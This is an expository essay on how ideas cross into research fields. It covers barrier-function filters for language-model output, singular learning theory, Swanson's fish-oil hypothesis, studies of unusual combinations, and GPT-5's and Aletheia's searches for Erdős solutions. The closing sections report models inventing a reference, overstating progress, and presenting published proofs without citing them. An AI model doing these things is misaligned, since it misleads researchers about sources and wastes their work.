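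The text so far is a legitimate state, because the model's probabilities for the next token depend on nothing else. But a car's position changes gradually, whereas a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. An unfinished sentence also may not have a meaningful score, because the classifier learned from whole texts and the filter applies it to fragments such as "It is a". The filter may also reject a sentence that begins by calling someone clumsy and goes on to praise them. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore tried a version that generates several tokens before checking the score.

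Finding a trustworthy $h$ is harder. A car can measure its distance to an obstacle, but nobody has a comparable instrument for harmful text. The theorem guarantees only that $h$ stays at or above zero, whatever $h$ measures. Miyaoka and Inoue acknowledge that designing $h$ is about as challenging as building a good reward model, the component of reinforcement learning from human feedback that predicts which answers people prefer. The classifier can therefore have the same kind of gap as the contract. If it misses some kind of harm, the filter will let that harm through even though the mathematical guarantee still holds.

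Later papers chose different states but also needed a source for $h$. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025) used as the state the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and treated each layer as a step in time. They proved that steering only the first token is enough to keep the last token's toxicity score below a threshold, if the score is smooth and there is always some direction in which it changes. They did not design a controller to do the steering.

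Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* so that the score also keeps a fixed distance from the threshold. They write that their guarantees concern an idealized model and its score, "not the behaviour of a deployed LLM". The idealized model has continuous depth instead of separate layers and leaves out finite numerical precision and random token choice. Many real classifiers are not smooth enough for the proof, so the filter must use a smooth approximation, which reduces the safety margin by the approximation's largest error.

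Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, instead learned $h$ from answers that people or automated classifiers had labelled safe or unsafe. They used the model's hidden state, the internal numbers it computes at each token. Because each label applies to a whole answer, every token in an unsafe answer counts as an unsafe example, even the harmless ones. They report that the method substantially reduced the success of ten kinds of attack across four model families, and say its guarantees depend on whether $h$ captures the intended safety property.

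This line of work has continued. Silvestre and colleagues cite the Keio work, Singh and colleagues build on Silvestre's model, and *RBCBF*, which uses barrier control, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka, in *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions*, use the filter to keep a chatbot on topic. Several of these papers are by control engineers and appeared at control conferences, so control engineers did at least as much as alignment researchers to bring the idea into alignment.

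### Statistics: how much room a solution has

Statisticians often choose between models by weighing how well each one fits against how many parameters it has. For a model with $d$ parameters and $n$ data points, a standard penalty is $\frac{d}{2}\log n$. This penalty assumes that, near the best setting, any small change to the parameters changes the model's predictions. Neural networks break this assumption, and models that do so are called singular. For example, if a network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, its output depends only on the product $w_1 w_2$, so many different pairs give the same output.

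The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked out what should replace the penalty, using algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. His theory, which he set out in a 2009 book, is called singular learning theory. Its central formula concerns the free energy of a region of parameter space, which is lower when the data make that region more probable:

$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n.$$

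Here $L$ is the loss per data point at the best parameter setting in the region, and $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. It is defined using the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. When $\lambda$ is low, the volume shrinks slowly because many changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. In this sense, a solution with a lower $\lambda$ is simpler.

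For example, if the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$, which matches the usual count of half the number of parameters. If the loss is $(w_1 w_2)^2$, the settings form a cross along the two axes, and $\lambda$ is only $\frac{1}{2}$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and both parameters between $-1$ and 1, the disc covers less than 0.01% of the square and the cross about 5.6%.

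This also explains the second term of the formula. Bayesian statistics weights each setting in proportion to $e^{-n \times \text{loss}}$, so the settings that matter are those within about $1/n$ of the best loss. Their volume is roughly $n^{-\lambda}$, so their total weight is about $e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}$. Taking minus the logarithm gives $nL + \lambda\log n$.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives values for a tiny network that must represent six features in two dimensions. One solution represents five of them as the corners of a pentagon, with $\lambda = 7$ and a loss of 0.06874. Another represents all six as the corners of a hexagon, with $\lambda = 8.5$ and a loss of 0.04819. With 100 data points, the formula gives 39.1 for the pentagon and 44.0 for the hexagon, so it favours the pentagon even though the hexagon fits better. With 1,000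 points, the values are 117.1 and 106.9, so it favours the hexagon. The switch comes at roughly 450 points, but the formula leaves out smaller terms that could shift this figure.

The people who brought the theory to alignment included Daniel Murfet, a mathematician with a background in algebraic geometry, and the alignment researcher Jesse Hoogland. Watanabe's coefficient describes a whole class of models, which is of little use to someone who wants to examine one trained network. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) therefore defines a version for the neighbourhood of a single setting $w^*$. Researchers estimate it by moving the parameters randomly around $w^*$, in a way that favours low loss, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) gives the estimate as

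$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left[\,\text{average loss nearby} - \text{loss at } w^*\right],$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the random movement favours low loss.

The theory's assumptions hold less well for networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method. Watanabe's result describes how Bayesian probability spreads over all parameter settings as data accumulate, whereas gradient descent follows one path and never compares the volumes of different regions. A network partway through training may not be at a minimum of the loss either. The formula therefore can't simply predict which solution training will reach, but $\hat\lambda$ can still be useful as a measurement.

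*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the coefficient during the training of two small transformers, one on language and the other on linear regression from examples in its input. The researchers divided training into stages according to when the coefficient rose, fell or levelled off, and compared these stages with separate measures of the networks' behaviour and internal structure. Changes in the coefficient coincided with changes in both. This suggests that the coefficient reflects something real about how a network develops, though it doesn't show that the geometry causes the development.

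Other researchers have since used the coefficient. The 2024 paper on attention heads adapts it to parts of a network, and *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) applies it to transformers that learn to sort lists. This meets the definition of uptake, at least among researchers who specialize in the theory.

### Was awareness or transfer the scarce thing?

The people who carried these ideas into alignment already knew the source fields, so nobody had to tell them the ideas existed. Gillian Hadfield had written about incomplete contracts since 1990, Miyaoka and Inoue were trained in control, and Murfet knew algebraic geometry.

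The ideas had also been available for a long time. Legal scholars wrote about the social side of contracts in the 1960s and 1970s, and economists took years to absorb it. Researchers noticed in the 1980s that backpropagation, the main technique for training neural networks, is closely related to optimal control, according to *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026). (According to the paper, no AI tools were used to generate its contents.) These delays don't prove that alignment researchers were unaware of the ideas, because for most of that time there were hardly any alignment researchers and no capable language models.

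Most of the difficulty lay in replacing something the source field could take for granted. Employers and workers already have courts and norms, and cars have sensors that measure distance. Watanabe's theory assumes a Bayesian average that nobody can compute exactly for a large network, but the researchers who adapted it found that the local estimate was a workable substitute. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described the substitute they needed and left it for others to build. The barrier-function papers rely on classifiers whose mistakes the theorems don't account for. So in these cases, awareness of the outside idea was less scarce than the labour and judgement needed to adapt it.

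However, ideas that did reach alignment are bound to favour that answer. If nobody in alignment has heard of a useful idea, there is no paper about it to examine, so these cases can't show how many such ideas exist. They do give a sense of how much hearing about an idea helps on its own. If an assistant had told a safety researcher about barrier functions in 2023, she might have started a year before the Keio paper, but she would still have needed a trustworthy $h$.

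## Swanson's fish oil hypothesis and the yield of unusual combinations

In the 1980s Don Swanson of the University of Chicago began to search the medical literature for useful connections between published findings that nobody had put together. He called them "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* points out that he was a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician.

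His first case, from 1986, concerned Raynaud's disease, a circulatory disorder in which blood stops reaching the fingers and toes, usually in the cold. One group of articles reported that patients' blood tends to be thick, with stiff red cells and platelets that clump together easily. Another reported that dietary fish oil has the opposite effects. The two groups did not cite each other. Swanson went through their titles by hand, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, and proposed that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients.

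Fish oil (A) changes properties of the blood (B) that are disturbed in Raynaud's disease (C), so A is worth testing on C. This doesn't prove that A will help. Thick blood might be a by-product of the disease rather than a cause, or fish oil might change it too little to matter.

The argument also depends on the direction of each link, which is easy to get wrong. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025) reverses both links in its account of the hypothesis, saying that Raynaud's patients have thin blood and that fish oil thickens it. Fish oil still corrects the problem in this version, so a reader would have no reason to suspect a mistake. Reversing only one link would have made fish oil look harmful.

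### The trial and the migraine case

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College soon tested fish oil on Raynaud's patients in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, then cooled their hands and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying illness, cooling no longer provoked an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's accompanied another illness did not benefit.

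This is encouraging but thin evidence. The researchers give a p-value of 0.05 for the comparison of 5 in 11 with 1 in 9, but Fisher's exact test, a common choice for groups this small, gives about 0.16. They also ran the trial for their own reason, that the fatty acids in fish oil help blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply. Their abstract reports blood pressure and flow in the fingers but not the thickness of the blood. The trial therefore supports Swanson's conclusion without testing the reasoning that led him to it. *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) makes the more modest claim that unconnected literatures are potential sources of new knowledge, which the trial does support.

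Few medical researchers followed up Swanson's hypothesis. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (Wren, 2004) reports a search for papers on Raynaud's and fish oil that found five. Three were about text mining (one of them Swanson's original), the fourth was the trial, and the fifth reported no significant effect on Raynaud's in patients with a different blood disorder. Judged by the four steps, the idea reached a clinical test but was little taken up in medicine. It was taken up far more by people who build search tools, who still use it as a test case.

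In his second case, from 1988, Swanson listed eleven indirect connections between migraine and magnesium deficiency. Swanson (2011) recounts in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* that H. Vosgerau had already made the direct connection in 1973, reporting that magnesium injections quickly ended migraine attacks in ten patients. Other papers cited Vosgerau's article only twice in the next fifteen years. In the ten years after Swanson's 1988 paper, Vosgerau's article and two other early reports drew about 57 citations, and all but two of the citing articles also cited Swanson. Finding a forgotten result differs from making a new combination, and is closer to GPT-5's later work finding old solutions to mathematical problems.

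Swanson guessed that doctors ignored the 1973 report because they knew of no mechanism, and that his eleven connections supplied several. The overlap in citations fits this account, but it would also appear if later authors had copied references from his paper, or if many of them were writing about search methods rather than migraine. Better support for the connection itself comes from *Low brain magnesium in migraine* (1989), which measured magnesium in patients' brains and found it low during attacks. *Magnesium in headache* (2011), a chapter in a book on magnesium and the nervous system, calls magnesium's role in migraine well described.

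### Open and closed search

These cases gave rise to a field called literature-based discovery, whose methods work in two modes. In closed search, the user names both A and C, and the program looks for B-terms that link them. In open search, the user names only A or C, and the program looks for B-terms linked to it, then for other terms linked to those B-terms. An open search can start from a substance to find a use for it, or from a disease to find a treatment.

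It isn't clear whether Swanson used open search for Raynaud's. *EpiphaNet* says he did: he read about the disease, noticed that patients' blood was abnormal, and then looked for anything that could correct it. Wren writes that Swanson did not use open search in either of his two famous cases. If Wren is right, these cases show that a method can support an existing suspicion, which is much less than finding the pair in the first place.

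The difference matters because an open search returns so many candidates. Wren built a network from 12.9 million biomedical records, linking any two terms that appeared in the same title or abstract. It had 112,805 terms and about 10.9 million links, so the average term had links to about 193 others. If each of those also has 193, a search that starts from one average term finds $193 \times 192$, or about 37,000, two-step chains. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about three years of full-time work. Many chains end at the same term, which reduces the number of distinct candidates, but very common terms such as "blood", which appears in 17.5% of the records, increase it. Wren concludes that most terms have an indirect link to most of the network, so choosing among links is harder than finding them.

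Closed search is manageable by comparison. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) repeats Swanson's search with modern software. The titles about Raynaud's contain 4,554 different words and two-word phrases, and the titles about fish oil contain 1,059. Only 27 appear in both, among them "blood viscosity" and "platelet aggregation". Someone who spent ten minutes on each could check all 27 in an afternoon.

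Swanson's figures show that keeping only the pairs nobody has written about does little to narrow an open search. The standard medical vocabulary of 2002 had 9,284 terms for diseases and 32,726 for substances, which makes over 300 million pairs. When he searched for a random sample of 846 pairs, mostly by title, 789 (93%) returned no articles. A gap in the literature is therefore what one should expect for any two terms, and is almost no evidence of whether the pair is promising. The same goes for Robin Hanson's proposal that models work through pairs of academic fields, since each pair of fields contains a vast number of pairs of ideas.

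Ranking the candidates is the usual remedy. The simplest score counts how many B-terms a candidate shares with the starting term, but this favours vague terms such as "blood" and "females", which share something with everything. Wren's alternative first measures how much more often two terms appear together than they would by chance:

$$M_{AB} = \frac{P_{AB}}{P_A P_B}.$$

If A and B each appear in 10% of records, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they appear together in 3%, the pair's score is 3. A chain from A through B to C gets the lower of its two links' scores, because one weak link weakens the whole chain. The candidate's score is the average over all the chains that lead to it.

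Wren tested this on associations that researchers already knew. His method averaged 43% on a measure of how early the strong associations appear in the ranking, while simple counting averaged 9%. But his method did worse than counting on Swanson's two cases. Counting placed fish oil 1,025th among the candidates for Raynaud's, and his method placed it 1,512th. Magnesium fell from 166th to 458th in the list for migraine. The lists also contained known associations, so the ranks among new candidates alone would be somewhat better. Still, someone checking from the top would have looked at hundreds of other terms before reaching fish oil or magnesium.

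### Tests that hide later papers

To evaluate a search method without waiting years for clinical trials, researchers usually give the program only papers from before a cutoff date and check whether its suggestions appear in later papers. In *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, the program had only records from before 1988, and magnesium ranked between first and fifth for migraine, depending on the filters. Earlier methods had ranked it between fifth and twelfth. These ranks are far better than Wren's, partly because the strictest filters kept only a few dozen of the 2,898 linking concepts. But anyone who replays a famous discovery already knows the answer and can adjust the filters until it ranks at the top.

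New discoveries make a fairer test. In *BioVerge*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave a language-model agent a database of almost 9 million biomedical publications from before 2024 and tested it on 177 diabetes-related relationships that researchers first reported during 2024. The search is closed, meaning that the agent receives both terms, such as heavy metals and diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease), and has to name and explain the relationship between them. Yang and colleagues report that the proposals became more novel and more relevant when the agent criticized its own drafts. For a chemical and a disease, the rules allow only three answers: the chemical causes the disease, treats it or has some other association with it, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

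Hiding later papers also biases the test, because an idea counts as right if somebody later published it and wrong if nobody did, regardless of its quality. The test therefore measures how well a program predicts what scientists do next, which is an awkward standard for a tool meant to suggest what they would otherwise miss.

According to Kastrin and colleagues, the programs used before language models mostly predicted links between isolated terms, and they stayed within biomedicine because only biomedicine had large free databases with standardized vocabularies. Language models can read ordinary text from any field and propose a whole hypothesis in sentences, so the approach can now be used in a field like alignment, which has no such vocabulary. Recent tests distinguish between a model's ability to find the right earlier work and its ability to combine that work into a new idea.

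*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang et al., 2025) tested the first ability with 1,386 papers from twelve disciplines, all from 2024 or later. For each paper, a model saw the research question and 75 candidate papers, two or three of which had inspired the work. When GPT-4o could select only three candidates, it included a given inspiration 45.7% of the time, compared with 4% for a random choice. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that models can find connections nobody has pointed out to them. However, they also found that models tend to select papers close to the topic. A shortlist of 75 also removes most of the difficulty of an open search.

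The task is much harder with a large collection. In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had helped or could have helped 207 of their recent computer-science projects. Systems then had to find those papers among 191,000, given only each project's initial question. An agent built on Claude Fable 5.1 placed 51% of the helpful papers in its top 20, but it may have seen the finished papers in training. The best of the other systems, which ranks papers by the similarity of their embeddings, reached 48%. Agents that planned their own searches found 42%, even though they could run an embedding search as often as they liked.

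These results are far above chance, and a list of twenty papers that included half of the useful ones would serve a researcher well. But the other helpful papers were missed because they were no more similar to the question than related papers that the researchers had rejected. Similarity can't tell the two apart, which is worrying for bridges between fields. The test probably understates the problem, because the researchers judged only papers that they had cited or that a search program had picked out, so a useful paper that both had missed could not count. The collection is also almost entirely computer science, while a system such as Idea-Catalyst attempts something harder by searching distant disciplines for ideas.

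*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested the second ability by giving models summaries of two earlier papers and asking them to predict the central insight of a later paper that built on both. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real insight. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75, roughly the score for an answer that has the right topic but misses the main contribution. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same. After training on this task, the small model scored 34% higher than Gemini 3 Pro. At least among these models, training seems to improve the skill more than size does. Here too, the models were predicting what researchers had published, and they did not have to find the two earlier papers themselves.

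### Do unusual combinations pay on average?

All of this effort assumes that unusual combinations are worth finding. The best-known evidence comes from Brian Uzzi, Satyam Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), who analyzed 17.9 million papers from all fields in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, published in Science. They took every pair of references in a paper and noted the two journals. Then they compared how often those journals appear together across the literature with how often they would if citations were shuffled at random:

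$$z = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

A high $z$ means a conventional pair, and a negative $z$ means a pair rarer than chance. Uzzi and colleagues called a paper conventional if its median $z$ was above that of the typical paper, and novel if its 10th-percentile $z$ was below zero. They counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations.

About 9% of the papers that were both conventional and novel became hits, nearly twice the overall rate of 5%. The rate was between 5% and 6% for papers with only one of the two properties, and about 2% for papers with neither. Papers with unusual combinations did well when most of their combinations were familiar, but hardly better than average otherwise.

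A paper needs very little borrowing to count as novel by this measure. A paper with 30 references has 435 pairs of references. If two of the references come from a journal that the field never cites, their pairings with the other 28 create 56 unusual pairs, which is more than a tenth of the total. Two citations to control theory could therefore make an alignment paper count as novel, whether the authors adapted a theorem or only mentioned it in the introduction.

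Feng Shi and James Evans (2023) measured surprise more directly in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts*, published in Nature Communications. They treated each of tens of millions of biomedical papers, physics papers and patents as a combination of contents (its keywords) and contexts (the journals it cites). A statistical model trained on past combinations estimated the probability of each new one, and the less probable the combination, the more surprising the paper. The model predicts normal combinations well. Given a real combination from the following year and a random one, it rates the real one as more probable about 95% of the time.

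More surprising papers were more likely to be in the top 10% by citations. According to the abstract of a 2019 preprint of the study, improbability predicted up to 50% of the likelihood of outsized citations and major awards. This doesn't mean that half of all surprising papers succeed. Shi and Evans also found that the surprises came most often from researchers in one field who solved a problem for readers in a distant one, rather than from versatile individuals or mixed teams.

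Gillian Hadfield, the barrier-function engineers and Daniel Murfet all fit this pattern, since they brought deep knowledge of their own fields to someone else's problem. By contrast, an alignment researcher who asks an assistant about control theory knows the problem well but hardly knows the method she is borrowing. The finding about outsiders may not apply to her, because an outsider can tell when the method's assumptions have failed, and she would have to rely on the assistant for that.

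*Prominent but Less Productive*, by Erin Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko (2017), found that scientists who did more interdisciplinary work received more citations but published fewer papers. The study covered almost 900 scientists at research centres and their 32,000 articles, and its measure of interdisciplinary work gave more weight to combinations of dissimilar disciplines. Leahey and colleagues suggest that such work is harder to think through and coordinate, and that it may also have more trouble with reviewers. They call it a high-risk, high-reward activity.

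All three studies mostly miss combinations that failed early, because these seldom become papers. This gap matters more than any of the studies' numbers. (Leahey and colleagues did look at a set of unpublished papers, but those projects had got far enough to be written up.) An example with invented figures shows how misleading this can be. Suppose researchers make 1,000 attempts at unusual combinations and 1,000 at ordinary ones.

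| | Attempts | Published papers | Hits | Hits per paper | Hits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual combinations | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary combinations | 1,000 | 500 | 25 | 5% | 2.5% |

In published papers alone, unusual combinations would appear twice as likely to succeed, but someone deciding what to try next would do five times better with ordinary ones. Nobody knows the real figures for attempts, so the true advantage of unusual combinations could be larger or smaller than it appears in published papers, or negative.

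### When combinations become cheap

A language model can propose combinations at almost no cost, and this changes the economics less than it seems. Let $g$ be the hours it takes to come up with a candidate, $c$ the hours it takes to check one, and $p$ the share of candidates that turn out to be useful. The average cost of a useful idea is then

$$\frac{g + c}{p}.$$

Suppose a researcher needs 10 hours to think of a combination and 40 to check it, and one in a hundred works. Each useful idea then takes her 5,000 hours. If an assistant cuts the 10 hours to nothing, the time falls to 4,000 hours, a saving of only a fifth. If the assistant's suggestions are also less promising than her own, so that one in two hundred works, the time rises to 8,000 hours, and she would have been better off without it. Producing more candidates doesn't reduce the hours per useful idea either, because she still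 has to check each one.

The cases here suggest that $c$ is usually large. Checking the fish oil hypothesis took 32 patients and 17 weeks and still left some doubt. Miyaoka and Inoue needed two rounds of experiments to check barrier functions for text, and the second cast doubt on the first. Kim and colleagues built their test around existing papers partly because nobody can verify a newly generated idea without carrying it out. Checking is harder still in alignment because researchers don't agree on what a successful check would look like.

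An assistant can still help a lot if it lowers $c$ or raises $p$. In the example, a tool that rejected half of the bad candidates in a few minutes each, and none of the good ones, would save nearly half of the 4,000 hours. For barrier functions, the tool would have to warn the researcher at the start that she needs a trustworthy measure of harm.

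## GPT-5 as a literature searcher in mathematics

An outside idea is easiest to check when the question is whether somebody has already proved a given mathematical statement, because an expert can read the old proof and decide. In October 2025, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, did well at searching for existing proofs, but an OpenAI executive greatly overstated the result when announcing it.

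### The claim and its correction

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website and marks each one as open or solved. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts how Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University thought problem 339 looked too easy to still be open when he was browsing the site. He asked ChatGPT about it, and it pointed him to a paper that solved it. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then asked GPT-5 about every problem Bloom listed as open.

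Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes him explaining that "open" on his site means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions he hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post.

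Some of the criticism was also wrong. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own. But GPT-5 had named the papers, and Sellke's post had described the problems as "listed as open". It was Weil's post that left out the earlier mathematicians.

Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) published a fuller account in November, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. Seven of its 14 authors work at OpenAI, including Weil and Sellke, and Sawhney has since taken leave from Columbia to join the company. OpenAI therefore had an interest in the outcome, but anyone can look up the old papers, and Bloom agreed that they solved the problems.

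The November paper lists published solutions to 10 problems and notable partial results on 10 more. The eleventh problem in Weil's count for the second group was probably problem 1041, where GPT-5 helped correct a misprint. Bloom's site still listed 685 problems as open at the end of October, so the search found a full solution for about one problem in seventy.

### Why ordinary searches had missed the papers

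Erdős posed problem 339 in a 100-page paper with many other problems and roughly 700 citations. Someone following those citations would have had to work out which ones concerned this problem. GPT-5 Pro, a version of the model that reasons for longer, found the solution on the first try from a screenshot of the problem's page.

The answer to problem 515 was hard to find because it was written in different terminology. The problem is whether, given a function $f$ that is smooth on the whole complex plane and isn't a polynomial, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of $|f(z)|^{-\lambda}$ is finite for every $\lambda > 0$. The answer was in a 1984 paper that doesn't mention Erdős or his problem. The paper is about integrals of $e^{-F(z)}$, where $F$ is subharmonic, meaning that its value at the centre of any circle is at most its average around the circle. If $F = \lambda \log|f|$,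 then $e^{-F} = |f|^{-\lambda}$, which is the expression in the problem.

To apply the theorem, Sawhney and Sellke still had to check that the 1984 paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows the value minus infinity, which $\log|f|$ takes wherever $f$ is zero. GPT-5 pointed them to the passages that showed it does. (Bubeck and colleagues state the definition of "subharmonic" backwards, with the average below the value at the centre. This can't be right for $\log|f|$, whose value at a zero of $f$ is lower than any average.) GPT-5 later found a 256-page survey that notes the connection on page 27, so at least one mathematician had already made it.

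Problem 1043 concerns the set of points where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1. Erdős and his co-authors asked whether such a set always has a projection of length at most 2 onto some straight line. Pommerenke answered no in 1961 with an example in which every projection is longer than 2.386. His answer was a brief remark between two theorems, and the paper's review in MathSciNet, a standard database of mathematical publications, did not mention it. Most of the work behind the remark was in a 1959 paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

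GPT-5 deduced a partial result on problem 750 from a 1982 paper. It had not been asked for this deduction, and no search engine could have supplied it. The problem asks for a certain kind of graph in which any $m$ points include at least $(\frac12 - \varepsilon)m$ with no links among them. The paper shows instead that $(1-\varepsilon)m$ of the points can be split into two groups with no links inside either group. The larger group contains at least half of those points, which is enough. For example, with $m = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the larger group has at least 45 points, and the problem requires 40.

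In all these cases, GPT-5 found a statement by its meaning when a keyword search would have missed it because of its wording, language or place in a paper. However, GPT-5 searched only within mathematics and recovered finished answers, much as Swanson recovered the forgotten 1973 report on migraine.

### A link from statistics to optimization

Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a statistician at Berkeley, made a better test of linking fields. He and four colleagues had proved a theorem about covering a set $K$ of points with a short list. Each point has $d$ coordinates, none of them negative. The list is an $\alpha$-ratio cover if every point $\theta$ in $K$ has some point $\phi$ on the list with

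$$\theta_j \le \alpha\,\phi_j \quad \text{for every coordinate } j.$$

For example, suppose $K$ consists of all mixtures $(t, 1-t)$ of two ingredients. The single point $(\frac12, \frac12)$ covers all of $K$ with $\alpha = 2$, because no share exceeds 1, which is twice $\frac12$. The theorem is that any closed, bounded and convex $K$ (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) has a 32-ratio cover of at most $2^{8d}$ points. The statisticians wanted the theorem for estimating mixtures of probability distributions.

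In late August 2025, before the theorem was public, Zhivotovskiy gave it to GPT-5 and asked for similar results in different areas, naming geometry and statistics. In a fresh session he ran for the paper, the model took eight minutes to reply. It named a 2000 paper in theoretical computer science, by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, on optimization with several objectives.

Suppose a buyer compares cars by speed and range. An approximate Pareto set is a shortlist such that, for every car on the market, some car on the list comes within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of it on both. If the coordinates are the objectives, the shortlist is a ratio cover with $\alpha = 1+\varepsilon$. Zhivotovskiy writes that the 2000 theorem looks unrelated at first and that a reader could mistake the reference for a hallucination. He saw the connection only after working through the proof.

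The proof divides each objective's range into steps of ratio $1+\varepsilon$ and keeps one option from each occupied box of the resulting grid. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an objective that runs from 0.001 to 1,000 takes 145 steps, and one that runs from a millionth to a million takes 290. If every objective lies between $1/R$ and $R$, the shortlist needs on the order of $(\log R/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$ options, so it grows with the range.

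Zhivotovskiy's theorem had no such dependence on $R$, but a factor of 32 is too coarse for choosing between cars. The computer scientists' work on finer covers led him and his colleagues to extend their theorem to any factor $1+\varepsilon$. For convex sets they needed only on the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d-1}$$

points, whatever the range. Each field gained something: the statisticians got a sharper theorem, and the optimizers got a bound without $R$ for convex problems.

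This case includes exposure, comprehension and transfer, which makes it stronger evidence than the Erdős searches. GPT-5 also went beyond the two areas that Zhivotovskiy had named. But he had asked for links to other areas, so the case supports the claim that models can find such links, not the claim that they do so in ordinary use. He also chose to write up a success, and nobody has counted how many similar queries fail. Statistics and theoretical computer science both state their results as theorems, so this link was easier to verify than a link to a field that doesn't.

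### A proof without its source

Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan contributed a cautionary case to the November paper. They had wondered for years about a problem in coding theory. There are $n$ points, with a line between every two. A clique is any group of two or more points together with all the lines between them. A parity check is a set of lines, and it catches a clique that contains an odd number of those lines. The problem is to find how many checks it takes to catch every clique. For three points, one check that includes all three lines is enough, since each pair of points contains one line and the whole triangle contains three.

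A simple argument with randomly chosen checks shows that about $n$ checks are always enough. GPT-5 first produced several faulty arguments that the number can't be much lower, one of which cited a nonexistent answer on a question-and-answer site. When Guruswami and Gopalan objected, the model gave an elegant and correct proof that at least $n/2$ checks, rounded down, are necessary. The two researchers then found a construction that needs exactly that many, without using the model.

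The researchers soon learned that Noga Alon had posted the same exact answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was identical to his. Bubeck and colleagues infer that the model reproduced Alon's proof without identifying the source. The match doesn't quite prove this, because the argument rests on a classical theorem and the model might have reached it independently. Either way, without the reference, the researchers spent time finding their own construction when Alon's paper already contained one.

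After they learned of Alon's paper, someone asked GPT-5 Pro in a new session whether it knew anything about the question. It gave the answer and cited the paper and theorem number. The second request was for existing knowledge rather than a proof, and the model version may also have differed, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

Other parts of the November paper suggest that whether GPT-5 invents references may depend on what it is asked to do. Sawhney and Sellke, who asked for sources, saw no invented references, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress. Timothy Gowers of the Collège de France also found invented references rare, but he got one when he asked GPT-5 Pro to justify a step in a proof. After he complained, it gave him a real and relevant paper but named the wrong authors.

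### How often models miss or omit a source

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 Erdős problems still marked open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that 13 of its answers correctly solved the intended problem, and that nine of those problems already had published solutions. Aletheia identified the earlier work in five cases. In the other four it presented its own solution without crediting the earlier work, which people found later.

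Feng and colleagues found no sign in the agent's logs that it had copied these four solutions, but it could have absorbed them in training, a possibility they call "subconscious plagiarism". Their experts found it harder to establish whether a solution had already been published than to check the mathematics. Their count of apparently new solutions fell from a high of nine to four as earlier work was found.

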